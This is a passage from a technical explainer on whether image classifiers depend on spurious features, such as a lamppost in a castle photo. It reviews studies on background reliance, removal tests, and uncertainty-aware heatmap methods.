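The castle network learned from ImageNet, so experiments with ImageNet classifiers are more relevant to it. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and vehicle. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet gave these results:

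| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% |
| Background only, with the object painted over | 17.8% |

Pasted pictures have the same editing flaws whether the new background comes from the right class or a misleading one, so the 6-percentage-point difference in accuracy between the two kinds measures the effect of a misleading background. Across the five ImageNet networks tested, this difference ranged from 6 to 14 points. Cutting and pasting lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 14 points even when the new background came from the right class. Without the right-class pictures as a control, most of the accuracy loss would have looked like dependence on the background.

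Xiao and colleagues also report that the classifier gets about 35% of the pictures right in their original form but wrong when the object is on a random background. Some of these errors come from the editing itself, because the original pictures were unedited. The researchers then searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found one that made the classifier choose the background's class, though such combinations may be rare in ordinary photographs.

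### Objects that trigger a class on their own

A classifier can depend on the background as a whole without depending on any particular object in it. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) looked for specific features. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they took the five units in a network's next-to-last layer that contributed most to the class, and asked crowd workers whether each unit responded to the labelled object, a separate object or the background. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 units to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extends the survey to all 1,000 classes and reports 630 spurious features in 357 of them. For 15 classes, all five features were spurious.

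Singla and Feizi tested whether other networks used these features by adding noise to the corresponding regions. For the class "drake", noise on any of the spurious regions lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any of the bird regions lowered it by less than 5%. Across classes, noise on spurious regions reduced accuracy about as much as noise on the objects. But they selected the regions using activation maps, so the test partly relies on the kind of map whose accuracy is in question here.

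Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, used a stricter criterion. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to trigger a class when the labelled object is absent. To find candidates, they split the score of each class $k$ into contributions from separate patterns:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

Each $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is the contribution of one pattern that varies among the training images of the class. One researcher inspected the ten most promising patterns for each class, and a second checked the selection. They agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

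A bird feeder is fully visible in about 15% of ImageNet's training pictures of hummingbirds, and partly visible in another 15%. Neuhaus and colleagues collected web photographs that showed feeders but no hummingbirds, and four ImageNet classifiers labelled them "hummingbird". The photographs were not edited, so editing flaws cannot explain the result. However, many of them contain nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so no label would have been correct. The photographs of bees on a feeder are better evidence, because "bee" is one of the classes and the classifiers still labelled them "hummingbird".

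The bird feeder example shows that an ImageNet classifier can learn to associate an ordinary man-made object with a class. A lamppost could affect the castle score without meeting this strict criterion, as it does in the toy network.

### Current vision models

Newer models still depend on context. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 of them, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and models trained on both images and text. Replacing an object's surroundings with black, white or noise lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points. When the object was removed and the hole filled in, six representative models choosing among 1,000 classes still predicted the missing object's class in 13.3% of images on average.

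They also pasted objects into scenes from other classes, ranked by how different each class was from the object's own. Accuracy fell as the difference grew, and was about 9 to 19 points lower in the most different scenes than in the most similar ones. They still found this trend in all 35 models after accounting for the object's size and position, the choice of picture, and visible seams around the pasted object.

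With some backgrounds, however, accuracy rose as the mismatch grew, more often in human environments than in nature. The castle photograph is set on a street, which is a human environment, so these averages are weak evidence about whether its street furniture helps or hinders the classifier.

Bersch and colleagues found one way context can override the object in a vision transformer, a model that divides a picture into patches and combines information from them into one decision. In some of the model's errors, many individual patches indicated the correct object, but the final decision did not. A simple re-ranking based on the patches corrected some of these errors and raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points.

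Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, measured dependence patch by patch. A vision transformer can process a picture with a patch missing, so they could leave patches out without filling the gaps. For each of the 196 patches, they recorded how far the confidence in the correct class fell:

$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

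where $\hat{y}$ is the confidence for the full picture and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ the confidence without patch $k$. They then divided the largest drop outside the box around the labelled object by the largest drop inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential patch is outside the box.

For pictures that all the models classified correctly, the ratio averaged 0.64 for a transformer with ordinary supervised training. It was 0.68 for MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures, and 0.35 for DINO, in which one network learns to match another. All three had the same architecture, so a classifier's dependence on things around the object can vary with how it learns.

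The average ratio was above 2.5 in all three models for ping-pong balls, pucks and space bars. These objects can be as small as one patch, and the rest of the keyboard counts as outside the space bar's box. A high ratio therefore does not always mean the model uses something incidental. The method can also underestimate dependence on a lamppost that covers several patches, because removing one patch leaves the others in place.

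### A removal test for the lamppost

These studies make it plausible that VGG16 depends on lampposts, but they do not show that it does. A removal test could settle the question for the castle photograph and for similar pictures:

1. Record the castle score, the scores of the strongest rivals and the decision for the original photograph.
2. Remove the lamppost in several ways, for example by covering it with grey, blurring it or repainting the wall and sky behind it.
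3. Make the same edits to several control patches of the same size and shape, some on the castle and some on the sky or the street.
4. Record the scores and the decision after each edit.
5. Repeat this for many castle photographs that contain lampposts.
6. Paste lampposts into castle photographs without them and into scenes without castles. Paste plain posts of the same size into the same places as a control.

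The control patches serve the same purpose as the same-class backgrounds of Xiao and colleagues. If $S$ is the castle score, the estimated effect of the lamppost is

$$D = \big[S(x) - S(x_{\text{no lamppost}})\big] - \big[S(x) - S(x_{\text{control}})\big] = S(x_{\text{control}}) - S(x_{\text{no lamppost}})$$

Suppose the castle score is 11.0, as in Montavon's example. Removing the lamppost lowers it to 10.3, while removing a control patch lowers it to 10.8 on average. The lamppost then accounts for about 0.5 of the castle score, the difference between the two. If the "church" score stays at 9.5, the classifier still predicts "castle". If individual control edits lower the castle score by between 0 and 0.9, the lamppost's drop of 0.7 is not unusual, and this photograph alone would be weak evidence that the lamppost matters.

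A small or negative $D$ is also inconclusive, because repainting the lamppost adds new castle wall, which may raise the score and offset the loss of the lamppost. Pasting in a lamppost makes the opposite change, so it would be good evidence of dependence if the lamppost raised the castle score more than a plain post did. The test should also remove the lamppost and the car together, in case other objects make up for the missing lamppost.

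Following Neuhaus and colleagues, one could also use unedited photographs to check whether street scenes with lampposts but no castles get higher castle scores than similar scenes without lampposts. The streets might differ in other ways, such as the age of the buildings, so this check works best alongside the edits.

If the score does depend on the lamppost, the training images may show why. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) traces a classification back to regions of particular training images. The method might highlight lampposts in training images of castles. But it uses gradients to find these regions, so somebody would still have to count how often lampposts and castles appear together.

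### How removal itself can mislead

A classifier may also respond to the edit itself. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly classified as "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Someone relying on a simple removal test would have concluded that the model depended on those parts.

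They call this kind of distortion missingness bias. To measure it, they compare how often a model chooses each class for masked pictures, $x'$, and for complete ones, $x$:

$$\text{bias}(f) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\text{Class}(f(x'))\big] \,\Big\|\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{Class}(f(x))\big]\Big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of frequencies are equal. Suppose a model calls half of the complete scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones. The bias is then

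$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

The measure can miss errors that cancel out. If masking changed as many answers from "healthy" to "tumor" as from "tumor" to "healthy", the frequencies would stay the same and the bias would be zero, however many answers had changed. A low value therefore doesn't guarantee that masking one lamppost in one photograph will leave the prediction unchanged.

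Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction called MCal. It leaves the network as it is and adjusts its class scores $z$ with a linear formula:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected answer for a masked picture matches the network's original answer for the complete picture as often as possible. Because the bias grows with the masked share of the input, they recommend a separate correction for each share. On medical images, texts and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining the model on masked data or changing its architecture. It also improved the explanations from two methods that mask parts of the input and did not reduce accuracy on complete inputs.

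For the lamppost, however, MCal could hide the effect the test is meant to find. Some of the masks used to fit it will cover evidence the network needs, yet MCal is still fitted to preserve the original answer. A correction that favours "castle" when part of the picture is missing might compensate for the loss of a lamppost that VGG16 depends on. The result would also describe VGG16 with the correction rather than VGG16 alone.

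With 1,000 ImageNet classes, $W$ and $b$ contain 1,001,000 numbers, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that the correction can also overfit when there are many classes. They suggest a simpler version that rescales each class score separately, which would need only 2,000 numbers.

A lamppost usually covers a small part of a photograph, so the bias should be weaker than with the large masks in many of these experiments. VGG16 cannot leave patches out as a transformer can, so repainting is the most natural way to remove the lamppost. Repainting the control patches can then show how much repainting alone changes the castle score.

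## Experiments on heatmaps with uncertainty estimates

A removal test needs somebody to find the lamppost and repaint the picture, while a computer can produce 100 heatmaps unaided. Percentile heatmaps would therefore be a useful shortcut if uncertain relevance reliably marked features that a classifier doesn't depend on. The experimental evidence for this is mixed, because some uncertain pixels strongly affect the classifier's output, and some heatmaps are very consistent for reasons unrelated to their accuracy.

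### Digits on random photographs

In their 2025 journal study, Bykov and colleagues placed handwritten digits on randomly chosen photographs and trained small convolutional networks to name the digit. The backgrounds carry no information about the label, so all positive relevance should fall on the digit. They obtained 100 posterior samples with each of three methods: an ensemble of 100 separately trained networks, the Laplace approximation and MC dropout. For each of 10,000 test pictures, they computed 100 LRP-ε heatmaps per method.

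One of their measures is the share of positive relevance that falls on the digit:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{digit}} \max(0, R_i)}{\sum_{i \in \text{picture}} \max(0, R_i)}$$

The other measure, the AUC, is the chance that a random pixel of the digit has a higher value in the map than a random pixel of the background. Guessing would give 0.5. The baseline is an ordinary heatmap of the network with its average weights. Bykov and colleagues report this baseline only for the Laplace approximation and dropout.

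| Map | Ensemble: AUC / share | Laplace: AUC / share | Dropout: AUC / share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 0.54 / 0.85 | 0.53 / 0.92 |
| Average | 0.50 / 0.94 | 0.50 / 0.85 | 0.51 / 0.91 |
| Intersection (5th percentile) | 0.16 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 0.78 | 0.17 / 0.99 |
| Union (95th percentile) | 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.86 / 0.70 | 0.86 / 0.87 |

With dropout, the intersection map reduced the background's share of positive relevance from 8% to 1%. With the Laplace approximation, the share rose from 15% to 22%, and its standard deviation was 0.41, compared with 0.03 for dropout. The digit's share then had a mean of 0.78, for which the largest possible standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.78 \times 0.22} \approx 0.41$, and this occurs only if every value is either 0 or 1. So in about 78% of the pictures nearly all the positive relevance was on the digit, and in the other 22% almost none was. Perhaps no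 pixel stayed positive in those pictures and the software recorded the digit's share as zero, but Bykov and colleagues don't explain the figure.

The intersection map's AUC of about 0.16 means that most of the digit had lower values than the background. With dropout and the ensemble, there was almost no positive relevance on the background, so most of the digit must have had negative relevance. These networks could use only the digit to classify the image, but the 5th percentile heatmap still showed most of it in blue, as it did the lamppost in the 2020 castle picture.

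This may be because the percentile maps mainly show where relevance varies most, which is on the digit. If a pixel's relevances follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $s$, their 95th percentile is $1.64s$ and their 5th is $-1.64s$. Ranking pixels by one percentile then gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by the other, so the two AUCs add up to 1. The reported AUCs come close to this, adding up to between 1.01 and 1.04.

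Bykov and colleagues recommend the union map for seeing everything the networks have learned about the object and the intersection map for finding features that almost certainly belong to it. The results support this use of the intersection map for dropout and the ensemble. But the backgrounds were random, so the experiment can't show whether the maps would highlight a background object that often appears with the label, as lampposts might with castles.

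A percentile map also can't show which features the same network uses together, so Bykov and colleagues grouped the sampled heatmaps of a single picture using SpRAy, the method Lapuschkin and colleagues had used on heatmaps of many pictures. The heatmaps for a picture of trousers fell into seven groups, each with its own average map. For the castle, one group might highlight the towers and another the lamppost, and the size of each group would show how common that pattern was among the samples.

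### Cancer cells in tissue images

The same study tested percentile heatmaps on 22,302 small images of lung tissue from 200 cancer patients. A VGG16 with extra dropout layers learned to tell cancer from other tissue and classified 87% of the test images correctly. Pathologists had marked individual cancer cells in some of the images, so Bykov and colleagues could measure how well each heatmap picked out those cells:

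| Map | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 0.596 |
| 5th percentile (intersection) | 0.614 |
| 25th percentile | 0.654 |
| Baseline | 0.653 |
| Average | 0.664 |
| 50th percentile | 0.682 |
| 75th percentile | 0.703 |
| 95th percentile (union) | 0.718 |
| 99th percentile | 0.720 |

Heatmaps based on lower percentiles were more cautious and highlighted fewer of the cancer cells. Bykov and colleagues suggest using low percentiles to direct a pathologist to the most reliable evidence first, and high percentiles for screening, where overlooking a small tumour is the greater danger.

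The differences between the maps are modest. The gap in AUC between the best and worst maps is smaller than the standard deviation across images, which is about 0.17. The test also used only images of cancer, so it doesn't show how often a union map would highlight tissue in a healthy patient. And it compared the maps with the pathologists' marks rather than with what the network depends on.

### Watermarks that stay red

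Bykov and colleagues also found that some spurious features kept their positive relevance at the 5th percentile. These were Chinese-language watermarks for the classes "carton" and "monitor" in the standard VGG16 trained on ImageNet, and photographers' watermarks for the class "horse" in a VGG16 that the team trained on PASCAL VOC 2007.

A spurious feature can therefore receive credit with high confidence. In these pictures, it would be wrong to treat a stable red area as part of the object. But the stability helps someone looking for faults in the classifier, because a cautious map still shows the watermark.

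Bykov and colleagues conclude that the maps confirm a Clever Hans effect, but they report no test with the watermarks removed. For ImageNet, they can cite separate research that found a dependence on watermarks and errors caused by it. The evidence for the horse watermark is weaker, because the deep network that Lapuschkin and colleagues tested hardly depended on it. The VGG16 in the 2025 study is a different network and may well have learned to use the watermark, but given Clark and colleagues' results with logos, its LRP heatmaps alone are not enough to show that it did.

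Bykov and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not evaluate their maps with users.

### Are uncertain pixels less important?

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, ran a pixel-flipping test on distributions of heatmaps, something Bykov and colleagues had considered difficult. They summarised each distribution with two maps, showing the average and standard deviation of each pixel's relevance. They deleted pixels in the order given by each map. In a second test, they started with a noisy image and restored pixels in the same order.

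If pixels with uncertain relevance were mostly credited by mistake, deleting the pixels with the largest standard deviation first should lower the classifier's score only slightly. The table gives the area under the score curve, averaged over the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion.

| Networks and heatmap method | Deletion by average | Deletion by standard deviation | Insertion by average | Insertion by standard deviation |
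|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, guided backpropagation | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Ensemble, integrated gradients | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| MC dropout, guided backpropagation | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| MC dropout, integrated gradients | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The pixels with the most variable relevance were about as important to the networks as those with the highest average relevance. This agrees with the digit experiment, where relevance varied most on the digit itself. Relevance can vary more for a pixel that strongly influences the output than for one with almost no influence, so a large standard deviation is a poor sign that a pixel is irrelevant.

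In the 2020 pixel-flipping test, the 5th percentile found the most relevant pixels better than standard LRP did. This doesn't contradict the finding that many variable pixels also matter. A pixel has a high 5th percentile only if its relevance is large compared with its variation, and such pixels can be the most important ones even when others matter too.

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro correct for the size of the relevance with the coefficient of variation, which divides the standard deviation by the average:

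$$CV_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}$$

In the toy network, the five samples gave the lamppost an average relevance of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.42, so its coefficient is 0.85. If the castle's five values are evenly spaced between 1.8 and 2.2, its coefficient is 0.07, which matches the intuition that the credit for the castle is more reliable. But the coefficient is misleading when the average is close to zero. A patch of sky with an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02 has a coefficient of 2, so it looks more uncertain than the lamppost even though every sample gives it almost no relevance. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro did not use this coefficient to order the pixels in their removal test, so it remains unclear how useful it is as a warning sign.

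They found that guided backpropagation varied less than integrated gradients, and they recommend it for producing confident explanations. But Nie and colleagues proved that guided backpropagation maps largely reproduce the input image, which suggests that the maps vary less because the image is the same for every posterior sample.

### Retraining the network from scratch

MC dropout and the Laplace approximation produce variants of one trained network. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand measured how much heatmaps change when training restarts from new random weights. They trained 30 networks of each architecture on ten ImageNet classes. The 30 ResNet-18 networks had similar accuracies, from 87.4% to 89.1%.

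For each picture they computed the average heatmap $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at every pixel, and compared their overall sizes:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert_2}{\lVert \sigma \rVert_2}$$

A signal-to-noise ratio below 1 means that the differences between networks are larger than what the networks have in common.

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
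| SHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

For a picture of a golf ball, one network's gradients highlighted an area that barely overlapped with the average map. Woerl and colleagues chose such examples by hand to show how large the differences can be. They found no connection between the ratio and the quality of the predictions, so a confident classification doesn't guarantee a stable heatmap.

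Part of the variation came from the order of the training images. When all the networks started from the same weights, the ratio for ResNet-18 gradients rose only from 0.69 to 0.83. In smaller networks, more layers and non-linear steps such as ReLU made the maps less stable, and more filters per layer made them more stable.

Averaging maps from $n$ networks raises the ratio by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, so with 30 networks a ratio of 0.59 becomes about 3.2. Woerl and colleagues recommend this for scientists who want to learn which features in the data relate to an outcome, such as which details of a tissue sample predict a tumour's response to treatment. These scientists care little about how any particular network behaves. Averaging could mislead on the lamppost question, because maps from 30 other networks could average out a feature that the castle network really relies on.

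Woerl and colleagues write that the variation doesn't make the individual heatmaps wrong, although some of them must be incomplete as accounts of the data. SHAP may have done worst because it responds closely to whatever each network uses. Grad-CAM's last-layer maps were the most stable, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that Grad-CAM can credit parts of a picture that can't affect the network's output. Neither result supports ranking heatmap methods by stability.

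Equally accurate networks can depend on different features. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) gives an example from electrical engineering, a signal that combines a sag (a temporary drop in voltage) with a flicker (a repeated fluctuation). Three posterior samples all classified the signal correctly, but their maps disagreed on whether the sag, the flicker or both had determined the decision. The maps came from occlusion, which hides parts of the signal and measures the change in the output. The disagreement is therefore better evidence of real differences between the networks than a disagreement between LRP maps would be, although hiding part of a signal can itself cause distortions.

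### Heatmaps under attack

Averaging over posterior samples can remove at least one kind of unreliable credit. Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021), in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, altered pictures slightly in ways designed to mislead the classifier. They then counted how many of the $k$ most relevant pixels stayed the same:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{|\text{Top}_k(R) \cap \text{Top}_k(\tilde R)|}{k}$$

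Here $R$ is the LRP heatmap of the original picture and $\tilde R$ is that of the altered one. In one example with a handwritten digit, the attack did not change how either an ordinary network or a Bayesian one classified the picture. Of the 100 most relevant pixels, 58 stayed the same in the ordinary network's heatmap and 93 in the Bayesian network's heatmap, averaged over 100 posterior samples. Tests on 500 digits and 500 pictures of clothing showed the same pattern.

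Their explanation starts from the fact that realistic pictures make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels. They model this part as a thin surface in the space of all pictures. The training data determine how a network's output changes along the surface, but not how it changes if a picture leaves the surface. For any network that fits the data, there is another that agrees with it on the whole surface and has the opposite gradient perpendicular to it. If the prior doesn't favour either, both are equally probable, and their perpendicular gradients cancel in the average:

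$$\mathbb{E}_{W}\big[\nabla_x^{\perp} f_W(x)\big] = 0$$

Carbone and colleagues prove this for infinitely wide networks with unlimited training data. Because attacks exploit these perpendicular directions, they hardly change the averaged heatmap.

The theorem is less useful for a lamppost. Removing it turns one realistic photograph into another, so the change runs roughly along the surface, where averaging leaves the gradient intact. The practical result may not carry over to the castle photograph either. Carbone and colleagues found only a marginal improvement on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, possibly because they could not approximate a deep network's posterior well enough. They avoided MC dropout, which was used to make the castle heatmaps, because it is not guaranteed to capture the full posterior.

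### Two confident methods that disagree

Physical theory can provide an outside check on heatmaps, which isn't available for photographs of castles. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Clare, Sonnewald and colleagues (2022) trained a Bayesian neural network to predict which of six types of ocean dynamics prevails at each point on a map. It used eight inputs, including water depth, sea level and a measure of how the wind twists the water. After training on the other oceans, it correctly classified 80% of points in the Atlantic.

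Clare and colleagues computed LRP relevances and Shapley values for many sampled networks. They counted a result as consistent if it had the same sign at the 25th and 75th percentiles, a looser standard than an intersection map at the 5th percentile. Both methods gave wind a strong positive role in the Atlantic's large rotating current, as physical theory predicts. Clare and colleagues concluded that the methods generally agree, which increased their trust in the explanations.

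For one of the six types of dynamics, however, sea level was irrelevant according to LRP but strongly relevant according to the Shapley values, both with high certainty. Clare and colleagues suggest that the network gives the wind so much weight that the LRP relevance of every other input looks close to zero by comparison, while the Shapley values still reflect how the output changes when sea level is added. The results varied little across networks with either method, so the uncertainty estimates did not reveal that the choice of method mattered.

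### Uncertainty from too few trials

Some error bars on explanations have nothing to do with the network's weights. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, studied LIME, a method that hides random combinations of regions in a picture, records the classifier's output each time and fits a linear formula to the results. Two runs of LIME can give different answers because they hide different combinations. Slack and colleagues' version, BayesLIME, treats the fit as a Bayesian regression:

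$$f(z) = \phi^{\top} z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi(z)}\Big)$$

The vector $z$ records which regions are visible, $\phi$ contains the credit for each region, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to pictures close to the original. The regression yields an interval for each region's credit. BayesSHAP does the same for Shapley values.

To test the intervals, Slack and colleagues computed them from 100 altered pictures and checked how often they contained the result computed from 10,000. A 95% interval should contain that result 95% of the time. For VGG16 on four ImageNet classes, the rate was 91% to 95% for BayesLIME's intervals and 89% to 95% for BayesSHAP's. Across all their data, including handwritten digits and tables of criminal records and loan applications, the lowest rate was 88%.

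These intervals measure only the uncertainty from testing a limited number of altered pictures on one fixed classifier, whereas B-LRP measures how the credit varies across classifiers sampled from a posterior. The intervals narrow as more pictures are tested. For the original toy network, unlimited pictures would narrow the lamppost's credit to exactly 0.5, although it ranges from −0.1 to 1.1 across the five posterior samples.

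A narrow interval also doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Slack and colleagues note that a linear formula may fit badly when the classifier is strongly non-linear, and they estimate this mismatch separately. The "true" credit in their test is the credit LIME or SHAP itself assigns after many trials. If greying out the lamppost misleads the classifier, more trials will only measure that effect more precisely.

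### Significance tests for highlighted regions

A significance test seems to promise a clear answer to whether a highlighted lamppost is a false positive. Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, developed such a test for heatmaps, with brain scans as the main example. It compares the highlighted region $M$ with the same region in a reference scan of a healthy person. The null hypothesis is that the average brightness is the same in both apart from noise:

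$$H_0:\ \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} s_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} s_i^{\text{ref}}$$

An ordinary test finds a difference too often here, because the highlighted region depends on the scan being tested. Miwa and colleagues correct for this by calculating how often noise alone would produce such a large difference among scans with the same highlighted region. In a scan without a tumour, the ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.00 and the corrected test gave 0.43. In a scan with a tumour, both gave 0.00.

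The correction prevents false alarms about the scan, but the hypothesis doesn't involve the classifier's output. Suppose the reference were a photograph of the same castle without the lamppost. The lamppost would differ clearly from the wall in that photograph, so the test would find the region significant even if lampposts had no effect on the network's output. *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (2023) describes a version that compares the average pixel value inside the highlighted region with the average outside it. A dark lamppost in front of a bright wall could be significant under that test too.

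Miwa and colleagues also describe a 2020 method by Burns and colleagues that addresses the lamppost question much more directly. It is a removal test with a controlled rate of false alarms, which replaces a feature with a plausible alternative and checks whether the model's prediction changes more than one would expect. Miwa and colleagues object that a picture with $n$ pixels has $2^n$ possible regions, far too many to test, so somebody has to choose a few, and using the same picture to choose them brings back the bias. One could avoid much of this problem by using one photograph to decide to test lampposts and then running the test on others.

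### Uncertain heatmaps and uncertain predictions

Another family of maps looks similar but shows which parts of a picture make the *prediction* uncertain. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes these from maps of the average and variance of relevance across networks. Either kind of uncertainty can occur without the other. If every sampled network gives a building a 55% chance of being a castle and a 45% chance of being a church, and all rely on the same tower, the prediction is uncertain but the heatmaps agree. If every network is 99% sure of "castle" but some rely on the towers and others on the lamppost, the prediction is certain but the heatmaps differ, as with the electrical signal that three networks classified correctly for different reasons.

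Maps of predictive uncertainty are also tested differently. Researchers blur or reveal the highlighted pixels and measure whether the prediction becomes more or less uncertain. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) reviews these tests. A good result shows that the map found the pixels that make the prediction uncertain, but not whether a heatmap is right to credit a background feature such as a lamppost.

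Some studies map both the evidence for a classifier's decision and its uncertainty. *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* (2025) produces one map of the pixels that contribute to a deepfake detector's decision and another that traces the detector's uncertainty back to the image. Bykov and colleagues open their 2025 paper with a tissue slide coloured by the network's uncertainty about each patch. Red on that slide marks patches where the network is uncertain whether the tissue is cancerous or healthy, whereas red in their percentile heatmaps marks evidence for the class.

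## What variation across weights can and cannot separate

Many of these mixed results follow from what a percentile measures. A pixel stays red at the 5th percentile if its relevance is large compared with how much that relevance varies between the sampled networks. This doesn't guarantee that the classifier depends on the pixel or that the pixel belongs to the labelled object. A few small examples with invented numbers show how a pixel can have one of these properties without another. Their results follow from the definitions rather than from experiments.

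### A weak lamppost and a strong watermark

Suppose an object's relevance follows a normal distribution across the posterior samples, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Its 5th percentile is then

$$P_5 = \mu - 1.645\,\sigma$$

| Object | Mean | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Samples with positive relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 1.13 | over 99.9% |
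| Lamppost | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.13 | 0.53 | 84% |
| Watermark | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.76 | over 99.9% |

The intersection map shows the castle and the watermark in red and the lamppost in blue, although the watermark is the feature that should worry anyone checking the classifier. The watermark passes the same test as the castle because its credit is also strong and steady. An object stays red only if its coefficient of variation is below about 0.61, so a weak contribution can also pass if it is steady enough. With a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, the lamppost's 5th percentile would be 0.04, and it would be red.

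Nothing in this calculation shows whether the lamppost's credit is accurate. To see why, split the relevance in each sample $m$ into the object's real contribution $D_m$ and the explanation's error $E_m$:

$$R_m = D_m + E_m$$

If the heatmaps are accurate, $D$ has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and $E$ is always zero. If the lamppost has no effect on any of the networks, $D$ is always zero and $E$ has that mean and standard deviation instead. The relevances have the same distribution in both cases, and therefore the same percentiles. Only a removal test on the sampled networks would tell the two cases apart.

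In their 2025 study, Bykov and colleagues also propose UAI+, a map that avoids choosing a single percentile by colouring each pixel according to the share of samples that give it clear positive relevance. The lamppost would then appear as positively relevant in most networks, which is more informative than a patch of blue. But the watermark would still get the same colour as the castle, and the map would not distinguish an accurate 84% from a mistaken one.

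### Castles that always come with lampposts

Variation across weights can also reflect a gap in the training data. Take a linear model with the castle score

$$S = w_c x_c + w_l x_l$$

where $x_c$ and $x_l$ are 1 if the picture contains a castle or a lamppost and 0 otherwise. If the two objects always appear together in the training pictures, the data determine only the sum of the weights. Suppose there are enough pictures to fix this sum at 1, and that each weight has a standard normal prior, with mean 0 and variance 1. The difference $d = w_c - w_l$ then keeps the variance of 2 that it had before training. Since $w_c = (1+d)/2$, the posterior is

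$$w_c \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\big), \qquad w_l \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\big)$$

In a picture with both objects, each object's relevance equals its weight. The 5th percentile is −0.66 for both, so the intersection map shows both the castle and the lamppost in blue. The samples contain no information about which object defines the class, because the training data contain none.

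*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result for neural networks. If a weight doesn't affect the predictions for any training picture, and its prior is independent of the other weights, its posterior equals its prior. In the paper's example, the corner pixels of handwritten digits are always black, so the weights for these pixels in an accurately sampled Bayesian network are random draws from the prior. The paper also shows that other linear dependencies between inputs cause the same problem.

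The effect can be large. Izmailov and colleagues report that a Bayesian network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinarily trained one on normal CIFAR-10 pictures, but only 44% accurate on heavily pixelated pictures, where the ordinary network was 69% accurate. Ordinary training penalises large weights, which pushes weights that don't affect the predictions towards zero.

In the castle example, the same penalty pushes the difference $d$ to zero, so an ordinarily trained model ends up with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Removing the lamppost halves the model's castle score, and a standard heatmap would correctly give the lamppost half the credit. The intersection map would turn the lamppost blue because other weights fit the data equally well, even though this model depends on it.

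Pictures of castles without lampposts resolve the ambiguity. Suppose we add $n$ of them, each giving a target for the castle's weight with noise of variance 0.5, and the targets average 1. The castle's weight then has

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1+2n}{2+2n}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{2+2n}$$

and the lamppost's weight is 1 minus the castle's.

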